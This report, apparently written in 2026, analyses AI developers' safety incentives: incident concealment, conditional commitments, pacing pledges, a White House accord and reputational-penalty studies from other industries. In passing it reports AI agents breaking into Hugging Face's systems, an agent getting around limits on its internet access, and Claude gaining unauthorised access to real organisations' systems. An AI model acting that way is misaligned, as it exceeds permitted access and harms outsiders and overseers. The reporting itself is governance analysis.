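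Chan (2026) reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

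Both accounts could be partly true. A company that opens its systems to evaluators needs rules about what staff may pass on, and someone acting in good faith can break them. The company might also be tempted to enforce those rules more strictly against people whose work embarrasses it. A record of what the researchers shared and what the policy said would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not included those details in its public explanation.

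Whoever is right, colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator, and the researchers said this was already happening. SB 53 offers limited help. Its whistleblower protection covers certain safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

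### The concealment problem

Suppose a developer discovers an incident, and customers and recruits will impose a penalty of 100 if they learn of it. If the developer discloses the incident, it loses 100. If it says nothing and the incident has a 30% chance of coming out anyway, it loses 30 on average. A developer that discloses therefore loses more than three times as much, on average, as one that hides the same incident.

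A company does better by disclosing an incident only if the penalty for disclosure is at most 30% of the penalty for a concealed incident. Outsiders could raise the penalty for concealment to at least 333 or cut the penalty for disclosure to 30 or less. A cut to 30 would not weaken the incentive to be careful, because a company that conceals already expects to lose only 30. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) proves this for legal penalties.

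A court or regulator can announce such a discount in advance and stick to it, but thousands of customers and job applicants each react separately, and none of them can promise a developer that the others will be forgiving.

The number of incidents a developer reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents. One searches hard, finds eight and discloses them all. The other barely looks, finds two and discloses both. Anyone counting reports will think the careful developer is four times as dangerous. Even a heavy penalty for concealment won't fix this, because neither developer concealed anything.

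Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A company that hadn't scanned its transcripts would have had no such cases to announce.

Outsiders could treat a developer's silence as bad news. If everyone knows that a developer has searched for problems and could prove a clean result, it has every reason to publish one, so people can assume the worst when it doesn't. This inference doesn't hold when nobody knows whether the developer searched. An embedded evaluator could help by confirming how thoroughly the developer looked, even if it had to redact the findings.

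### What aviation does

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to collect the reports instead. NASA removes names and identifying details before sharing what it learns. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver applies only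 if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the pilot had not been found in violation in the previous five years.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act gives AI developers a comparable waiver. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so developers get some of aviation's confidentiality but not its protection from penalties. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something closer to aviation's protection for individuals. A supervisor would keep the names of employees who challenged a risky decision, while the public would learn only that someone had challenged it and who made the decision.

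NASA's anonymous incident reports help airlines learn from each other's mistakes, but passengers can't use them to tell which airlines to avoid. A similar system for AI would have the same drawback, and anonymity would be hard to preserve among a handful of developers, since the details of a major incident would often reveal its source. A regulator might do better to keep the contents of incident reports confidential but publish whether each developer had searched its records properly and reported on time. Customers could then punish a company for failing to look for problems without punishing it for every problem it found.

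## Have AI developers slowed down for one another?

Developers read one another's safety documents, and in some of these a company states what it will do if its rivals are more or less careful than it is. If repeated play keeps developers careful, such a promise should work like a conditional strategy, in which a rival knows what would trigger a response and loses by triggering it. A promise that only lets a company relax when others do is closer to an excuse for relaxing than to a conditional strategy of this kind.

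### Promises that depend on rivals

The most generous promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which says that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise covers the end of the race, when the threat of retaliation no longer works. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and a company that thinks it could still win has a strong incentive to decide that the rival doesn't qualify.

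OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, deal with the opposite case, in which a developer responds to a less cautious rival. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

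The clause is a weak threat because OpenAI says only that it "may" respond, so a rival can't count on it, and the conditions keep any response small. It mainly protects OpenAI from falling behind a careless competitor, which in the first payoff table means raising a lone safe player's payoff above 0. OpenAI must announce any change, though, which makes the clause harder to use as a quiet excuse. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not remain in this form.

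Google considers other companies' models when it decides whether its own is safe enough to release. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". That may be true of each release, but it is a poor rule for a whole industry. Suppose the first model with few safeguards creates a risk of 10 and each of four similar models adds 1, for a total of 14. Each of the four later companies can truthfully call its own contribution small, and none would achieve much by tightening its safeguards alone. Google lists this consideration for misuse, such as cyberattacks, but not for models that could automate AI research.

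In an earlier version, Google also said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Google has removed this from the current introduction but kept the point that some precautions do little for society unless every relevant company takes them.

Anthropic has changed its promises the most. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who doubted that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

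Anthropic weakened its promise to pause because it expected rivals to race, whereas a player using tit for tat waits for a rival to play unsafe before changing its own move. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the least careful would set the pace, but it acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen". The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones, as one of the people at the company who pushed for the change points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

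The current version, from July 2026, contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
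| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is the closest any of these companies comes to a conditional strategy. But it doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless or if evidence is lacking. If each of three rivals independently has an 80% chance of being careful, and Anthropic can find strong evidence of a careful rival's conduct half the time, the commitment applies only about 6% of the time. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

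Anthropic's commitment to slow down when it is in the lead resembles the pacing equilibrium in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, except that the commitment lapses once Anthropic loses its lead.

Both commitments also apply only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that help double the rate of AI progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that AI wouldn't count if it only kept progress from slowing, however large its effect. Until a model meets one of these conditions, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing if safety called for it.

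### A joint statement and a dare

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wanted Washington to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI research, and wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, its chief research officer and the chief scientist of Meta AI, all of whom have a great deal of influence over how fast their own companies move.

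Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Most of these people gave up little by signing, but such a statement can still build the trust that a stag hunt requires, though it changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

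OpenAI did slow down that summer, but not because a rival had. It paused training for two weeks from late July after its agents attacked Hugging Face (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). In August it was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). OpenAI paused again in September, after another agent got around the limits on its internet access.

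These pauses slowed OpenAI down, but they followed failures of its own security, and a company that can't contain its models has a reason to stop even if it has no rivals.

On 11 September, news broke that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The next day, the leaders of other laboratories seemed to agree. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Washington time, and Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, endorsed it an hour later. Altman followed at 12.30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

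Amodei had proposed three steps: companies would allow embedded evaluators, democratic governments would work with the industry to govern the pace of AI, and the US would seek to coordinate with China on safety. He accepted that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. Anthropic committed on its own to only the first step, which makes a company easier to monitor but doesn't slow it down. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman later said pacing didn't mean stopping, and that he backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards.

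None of the four promised that day to slow down by any specific amount. They may also have been addressing people outside the industry. Berkowitz suggests that, with elections seven weeks away and members of Congress demanding action, publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, was suspicious too. Late that night he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was either an election stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies already in front.

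His test is reasonable because an insincere company can endorse pacing as easily as a sincere one but is less willing to make sacrifices for it. Failing the test wouldn't prove insincerity, though, because a developer in a stag hunt can prefer mutual caution and still refuse to slow down alone.

### An accord without penalties

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

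1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

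The accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

In Han and colleagues' model, pledges worked because breaches were discovered quickly and punished severely enough. The accord has no punishment and doesn't guarantee discovery. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so a rival might never learn that the company had failed to comply.

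The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could give them a shared idea of what counts as careless. But the accord doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a set of products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant.

### Anthropic's delay

On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI faster than it had a year before. This broke no promise, because Amodei had asked for the industry to slow down together. But a rival checking Anthropic's conduct for signs that it was ready to slow down would have seen it speeding up.

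A better sign came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

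Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on the capabilities of later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei sees this experiment as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei said that no security incident prompted the delay to pretraining, which makes the delay different from OpenAI's pauses. The delay also came closer to passing Sacks's test than anything else Anthropic did that autumn, because the company slowed part of its work without waiting for a law or for a rival to do the same.

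Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. On its own, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer Anthropic would wait if every developer had to.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgments Gan's model uses, estimated what these measures would achieve (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

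| Measure | Median estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Delaying pretraining by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| Waiting 14 days, if kept up throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

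The delay to pretraining gains so little time partly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and all such forecasts are very uncertain. The estimates also exclude whatever those 100 employees achieve in their new work, which could matter more than the lost days. The group itself strongly favors pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

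A step can have a small effect on the race and still be expensive for the company that takes it. If the delayed model reaches customers six weeks late, Anthropic may lose business to whoever leads in the meantime. A rival judging whether Anthropic is sincere should look at that cost rather than at the two or three days. But the cost is hard to see from outside because only Anthropic knows how ready it was to begin in November.

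### Does a good example spread?

Amodei expects careful conduct by one company to lead its rivals to act more carefully too, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and that its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Anthropic's good practices also attract talented people, he says, so competitors for those people have to match them. He says recruits put pressure on other companies by telling them why they chose Anthropic, and that customers and the media sometimes apply the same pressure.

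The history of safety frameworks fits this account. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, according to the list of versions in Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*. This order doesn't prove that anyone copied Anthropic, because the British government was also urging companies to publish such policies at the time.

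A framework also costs rivals fairly little to copy. If a practice costs a company 0.5 and attracts recruits worth 1, rivals gain by adopting it. If a long delay attracts the same recruits but costs 2, rivals will admire it but not copy it. Anthropic's commitment to match a competitor's better precautions has the same limit, since it applies only when the cost is comparable or lower and no delay is required.

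Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect on recruiting is real and usually good. He objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, so it draws its rivals into that race as well as the race to be responsible. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that it still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first place. He also considers the "top" that Anthropic has in mind "woefully inadequate".

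The recruits' testimony may also be less informative than it seems. Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite whatever practice they think the company values, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about that practice.

Settling the argument would require knowing how much Anthropic speeds up the field and how much safer its example makes other developers. Gan's model allows a crude comparison. Under its assumptions, Anthropic would achieve almost as much by nearly stopping its own capability research as by persuading the whole industry to quintuple the share of its computing power devoted to safety. Copying a recruiting practice or a reporting format is a much smaller change than such an increase.

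Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

### What rivals did in response

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay within hours with an essay by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which would rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. At each limit, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model.

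OpenAI announced no new delay of its own. It pointed out that its earlier pauses had hurt its competitive position, and that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind. But it decided to publish changes over time in its models' scores on one technical measure of how well they predict text. That could help developers agree on how fast each of them is progressing, which any deal to limit speed would require.

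| Costly step | What prompted it | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training in July and September | Its own agents' escapes | No publicly known pause in response |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators in October | Amodei's own proposal | OpenAI begins a narrower programme in November |
| Anthropic announces its delay and 14-day wait in November | Its own safety standards | No publicly known equivalent by 5 December |

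Embedding outside evaluators is the only burdensome step that a rival has clearly matched, at least in part. Anthropic's example probably helped persuade OpenAI to let outsiders in, but OpenAI also had to convince governments and customers that it could control its agents after their break-ins.

It is too early to say that nobody will match Anthropic's delay. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked on 1 December whether anyone else would slow down, and rivals had only a few days to respond. One of them could also have slowed down privately, though a developer that wanted others to reciprocate would have good reason to announce it.

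Retaliation is even harder to find than imitation. A developer can threaten to race only if it isn't already racing, so for most of this period none of them could threaten much. The delay gave Anthropic a way to do so, because it could have offered to wait longer if its rivals also waited and to start sooner if they didn't. Instead, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its own progress on safety and security by January. Under that plan, Anthropic wouldn't reward a rival for slowing down in the meantime or retaliate against one for speeding up.

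## What does a scandal cost a firm in other industries?

AI developers have rarely responded to one another's caution or carelessness, but customers, lenders and investors can also make carelessness expensive. Economists have spent decades measuring how much companies in other industries lose when their misconduct becomes public. The losses can be very large, but mostly when the misconduct harms people the company does business with.

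### Measuring a lost reputation

Economists can't observe a reputation directly, so they infer its loss from share prices. A share's price reflects what investors expect the company to earn. If a scandal is likely to drive customers away or make banks charge more for loans, the price should fall as soon as investors hear about it.

An event study measures that fall. The economist first works out how the company's shares normally move with the market, often from about a year of earlier prices. That relationship and the market's movement on the day of the news give an expected change in the share price. The abnormal return is the actual change minus the expected change.

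Suppose a company worth $10 billion admits that it has overstated its assets. Its shares usually move by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. On the day of the admission the market falls by 0.5%, so the shares should fall by 0.6%, but they fall by 8.6%. The difference is an abnormal return of −8%, or a loss of $800 million, and only part of that loss is lost reputation.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Abnormal fall in market value | 800 |
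| Less fines that investors expect | 60 |
| Less damages that investors expect | 100 |
| Less the correction of the false accounts | 150 |
| Reputational penalty | 490 |

The correction accounts for the shares having been overpriced. If the company overstated its assets by $100 million and investors valued each dollar of assets at $1.50, the overstatement added $150 million to its market value. That $150 million would have disappeared once the truth came out, even if nobody thought any worse of the company. The remaining $490 million is the reputational penalty, which economists use to measure a reputational sanction.

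The reputational penalty is what remains after the other estimated losses are subtracted, so any error in those estimates changes it. If investors expected fines and damages twice as high, the penalty would be only $330 million. It also includes costs that have little to do with trust, such as the time managers spend on the investigation. The method also requires publicly traded shares, so for years it could not be applied to OpenAI or Anthropic.

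### Cheating investors

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) collected all 585 cases in which US federal authorities acted against companies over false accounts between 1978 and 2002. The official penalties look mild, since regulators fined only 47 of the companies and half of those fines were below $900,000.

Investors were much harsher, and shares fell by an average of 25% in a day when the first sign of trouble came out. News of a case continued for years, so Karpoff and his co-authors added up the abnormal returns on each day that brought an announcement. The 384 companies with enough data lost an average of 38% of their value. Fines and damages explain 8.8% of their combined loss of $152.5 billion, and the correction of the accounts explains 24.5%. The remaining two thirds is the estimated reputational penalty.

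For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation. Reputation would still account for more than half of the loss even if the companies' unreported legal costs had equalled all their fines and damages. Many companies in the sample failed or left the stock exchange before their cases were over, and the figures don't include their later losses.

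Whether such a penalty deters fraud depends on the chance of getting caught. A company that keeps its extra dollar when it escapes detection, and loses that dollar plus about $3.08 when it doesn't, profits on average from cheating if the chance of detection is below about 25%. For every 100 companies that corrected their published accounts in those years, there were 40 enforcement actions, but Karpoff and colleagues call any detection rate based on this ratio very rough. Nobody knows how many frauds stayed hidden. The penalty also falls on shareholders, while the managers who falsified the accounts may have sold their own shares at the higher price.

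Reputation accounted for more of the loss at companies that spent money on research or had large intangible assets, though both results fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The likely explanation is that customers and suppliers of such companies can't write everything that matters into a contract, so they have to rely on trust. AI developers fit this description well. A developer that lied to investors about its revenue, or to customers about what it does with their data, could expect a large reputational loss.

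### Polluting the neighbours

By contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that break environmental laws lose only about as much market value as they pay in legal penalties, and that companies with bigger penalties lose more. They concluded that the law disciplines polluters and that reputation does little to discipline them.

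*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, describes a study of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. When cases that the press first reported at settlement were left out, about a fifth of the loss might have been reputational, an amount too small to distinguish from zero.

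*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the original result and then repeated the analysis with newer data. Share prices fell by less than before, and the average reputational penalty was still statistically insignificant. The original sample ended before social media and before many investors began to screen companies for their environmental record, changes that might have increased the penalty. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the second isn't fully independent, but the newer data could have contradicted the first result.

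### One regulator, two kinds of victim

Something other than the victims may explain the difference between fraud and pollution. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) compares offences with different victims under mostly the same regulator. It studies penalties that British financial authorities announced between 2001 and 2011, when they said nothing in public until they had finished a case and set the penalty. Investors therefore usually learned about the offence, the fine and any compensation on the same day, which removes much of the guesswork in the American studies.

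The final sample had 40 cases, after excluding those in which news had leaked or something else had happened at the same time. In 26, the company had harmed its own customers or investors. For example, a subsidiary of Lloyds sold people unsuitable mortgage policies, and had to pay a £1 million fine and £140 million in compensation. In the other 14, the harm fell on outsiders. Several banks had neglected their checks for money laundering, and Deutsche Bank, while managing a sale of a truck maker's shares, had traded in them in a way that misled other investors.

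| Misconduct | Sample | Average change in market value | Reputational penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts, US | 384 companies | −38% | Two thirds of the total loss |
| Environmental violations, US | 478 violations | −1.69% at the first allegation | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Harm to customers or investors, UK | 26 cases | −2.62% | 2.31% of market value |
| Harm to outsiders, UK | 14 cases | +0.24%, not significant | None detected |

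The British offences were mostly much less serious than the American frauds, so the sizes of the share price falls aren't comparable. Comparing the two British groups is more informative. Companies that harmed customers or investors paid an average of 0.31% of their value in fines and compensation, while those that harmed outsiders paid 0.19%. That gap is far too small to explain the difference in share price reactions.

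Across all 40 cases studied by Armour and his co-authors, the reputational penalty averaged 1.41% of market value, fines averaged 0.15%, and fines and compensation together averaged 0.27%. The reputational penalty was therefore about five times the total payment. The paper concludes that companies lost about nine times what they paid in fines and compensation, but its figures support that ratio only for fines.

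The sample also has only 14 cases of harm to outsiders. The margin of error on their average is roughly two percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a modest penalty. When the researchers put most of the excluded cases back, the average fall for harm to customers and investors shrank to 1.3%, though the contrast between the groups remained. They also mention a larger study of corporate lawsuits from the same year, by Haslem, Hutton and Smith, which found smaller reputational losses than earlier work. They suggest that it may include many less serious cases. If so, the biggest estimates describe scandals bad enough to attract a regulator, and routine carelessness costs firms much less.

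### Why outsiders' losses count for so little

When a company cheats a customer, other customers have reason to think it will cheat them too. They pay less, ask for guarantees or leave. A lender who has read false accounts charges more for the next loan. People downstream from a factory that dumps waste can do none of this, because they never did business with it. The factory's customers may even have benefited, if the dumping kept prices down.

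A share price reflects what investors expect all these people to do. Disapproval, whether from investors or others, lowers the price only if investors expect it to cost the company money eventually. A company can therefore be widely disliked for harming outsiders without losing much value.

This is a serious limit for AI, because many of the worst harms people fear from it would fall on outsiders. OpenAI's customers lost nothing directly when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

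Harm to an outsider can also be evidence of a defect in the product, though, and the developer could lose business over it. A customer who reads that an AI agent broke into a stranger's servers may wonder what it would do on the customer's own. A leak at a paint factory is little evidence of the paint's quality, but an AI agent that ignores its instructions in one place may well ignore them in another. We can judge how much this matters in practice by looking at what customers have done after real AI incidents.

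If reputation protects customers better than outsiders, the law should do more to protect outsiders. In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues argue that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers or investors. During the period they studied, total payments were larger for harm to customers or investors, because only cheated customers received compensation. They add that banks later faced far larger penalties for manipulating interest rates and currency markets.

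### When one company's scandal hurts its rivals

A scandal at one company can help its rivals by sending them customers, or hurt them if the public decides that the companies are probably all the same.

In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues estimated how the scandal affected BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, the other German brands on the American market. Some buyers switched to these brands from Volkswagen, but more lost confidence in German cars generally, and others gave up on diesel. Overall, the three brands lost sales because of the scandal.

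The chemical industry had a similar experience after December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

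A shared reputation weakens each company's reason to be careful. Suppose an accident would cost five companies 100 in total, and one of them could prevent it by spending 30. The company would spend the 30 if the whole loss fell on it, but not if the loss were divided equally, because it would then save itself only 20. Yet preventing the accident would leave the five companies better off by 70 in total.

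But the other four now have 80 at stake in what the fifth one does, so they have a reason to police it. If they stood to gain its customers instead, they would have no such reason and might prefer to keep their own safety methods secret. Companies are therefore under more pressure to be careful themselves when customers can easily tell them apart, and they have more reason to look after one another's safety when they share a reputation. They may still fail to do so, because each would like the others to do the work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists this free riding among the main obstacles to self-regulation, along with the risk that bad companies join a scheme to hide their conduct.

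Nash, writing about environmental codes, observes that trade associations have begun to regulate their members only in industries that the public and government regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Two of the best-known attempts at such regulation followed the Bhopal disaster and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

### Responsible Care

In 1989 the trade association of the largest US chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which was supposed to make the companies safer and cleaner and so regain the public's trust. Every member had to sign up to ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than a hundred management practices.

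The codes listed practices for companies to follow but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

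Supporters hoped that embarrassment in front of other executives, new professional norms and sharing good methods would be enough. King and Lenox tested this with federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business, so that size alone wouldn't make a plant look careless.

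They found no evidence that members improved faster than other companies. The companies that joined tended to be bigger and better known, and they polluted more for their size and type of business. These companies had the most to gain from the programme's good name.

That good name could also do harm. King and Lenox warn that a common code can act as a "smoke screen", because careful and careless companies look alike once they all belong. After an accident, a company can point to its membership as proof that it took safety seriously. Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), an earlier report to Australia's Criminology Research Council, found that collective action problems weakened the scheme.

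The programme was meant to change more than emissions. It might have reduced the risk of an explosion or improved emergency planning, but major accidents are too rare to show whether it did. Companies also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data don't cover.

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others less after Responsible Care began. Investors may have had good reason to feel reassured, if the programme made accidents less likely. But together with the emissions data, the result suggests that an industry can repair its reputation more easily than its conduct. A scheme that calms the public without making companies safer reduces the pressure on them to improve.

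Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had since replaced the programme's old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Unlike the chemical association, INPO inspects plants. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, teams of about 20 regularly visit each one. INPO gives its assessment to the company concerned, and then all the plants receive grades at a conference of the utilities' chief executives.

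An executive with a poor grade has to face the heads of the other companies. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), a manager who had watched INPO for years described chief executives being "really challenged by their peers" about their decisions and results. Another member said they took such an interest in one another because "the industry knows we sink or swim together." The title of the standard history, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, makes the same point.

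Two other institutions give the grades more force. The utilities' mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a bad grade can cost a company money directly. The other institution is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice chosen to show the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. Even occasional reports are enough to show other companies that INPO can go to the regulator.

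| | Responsible Care in its first decade | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a company | The company itself | A visiting team |
| What the standards demand | Management practices, with targets the company sets | Good performance at each plant |
| Who sees the results | The trade association | The other chief executives and the insurer |
| What can follow a bad result | An offer of help | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, a report to the regulator |

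Rees based his account on well over a hundred interviews. He describes safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change. His account is good evidence of how INPO worked, but weaker evidence of how much it achieved. Every US nuclear operator joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the federal regulator also tightened its rules after the accident. Some of the improvement would probably have happened without INPO.

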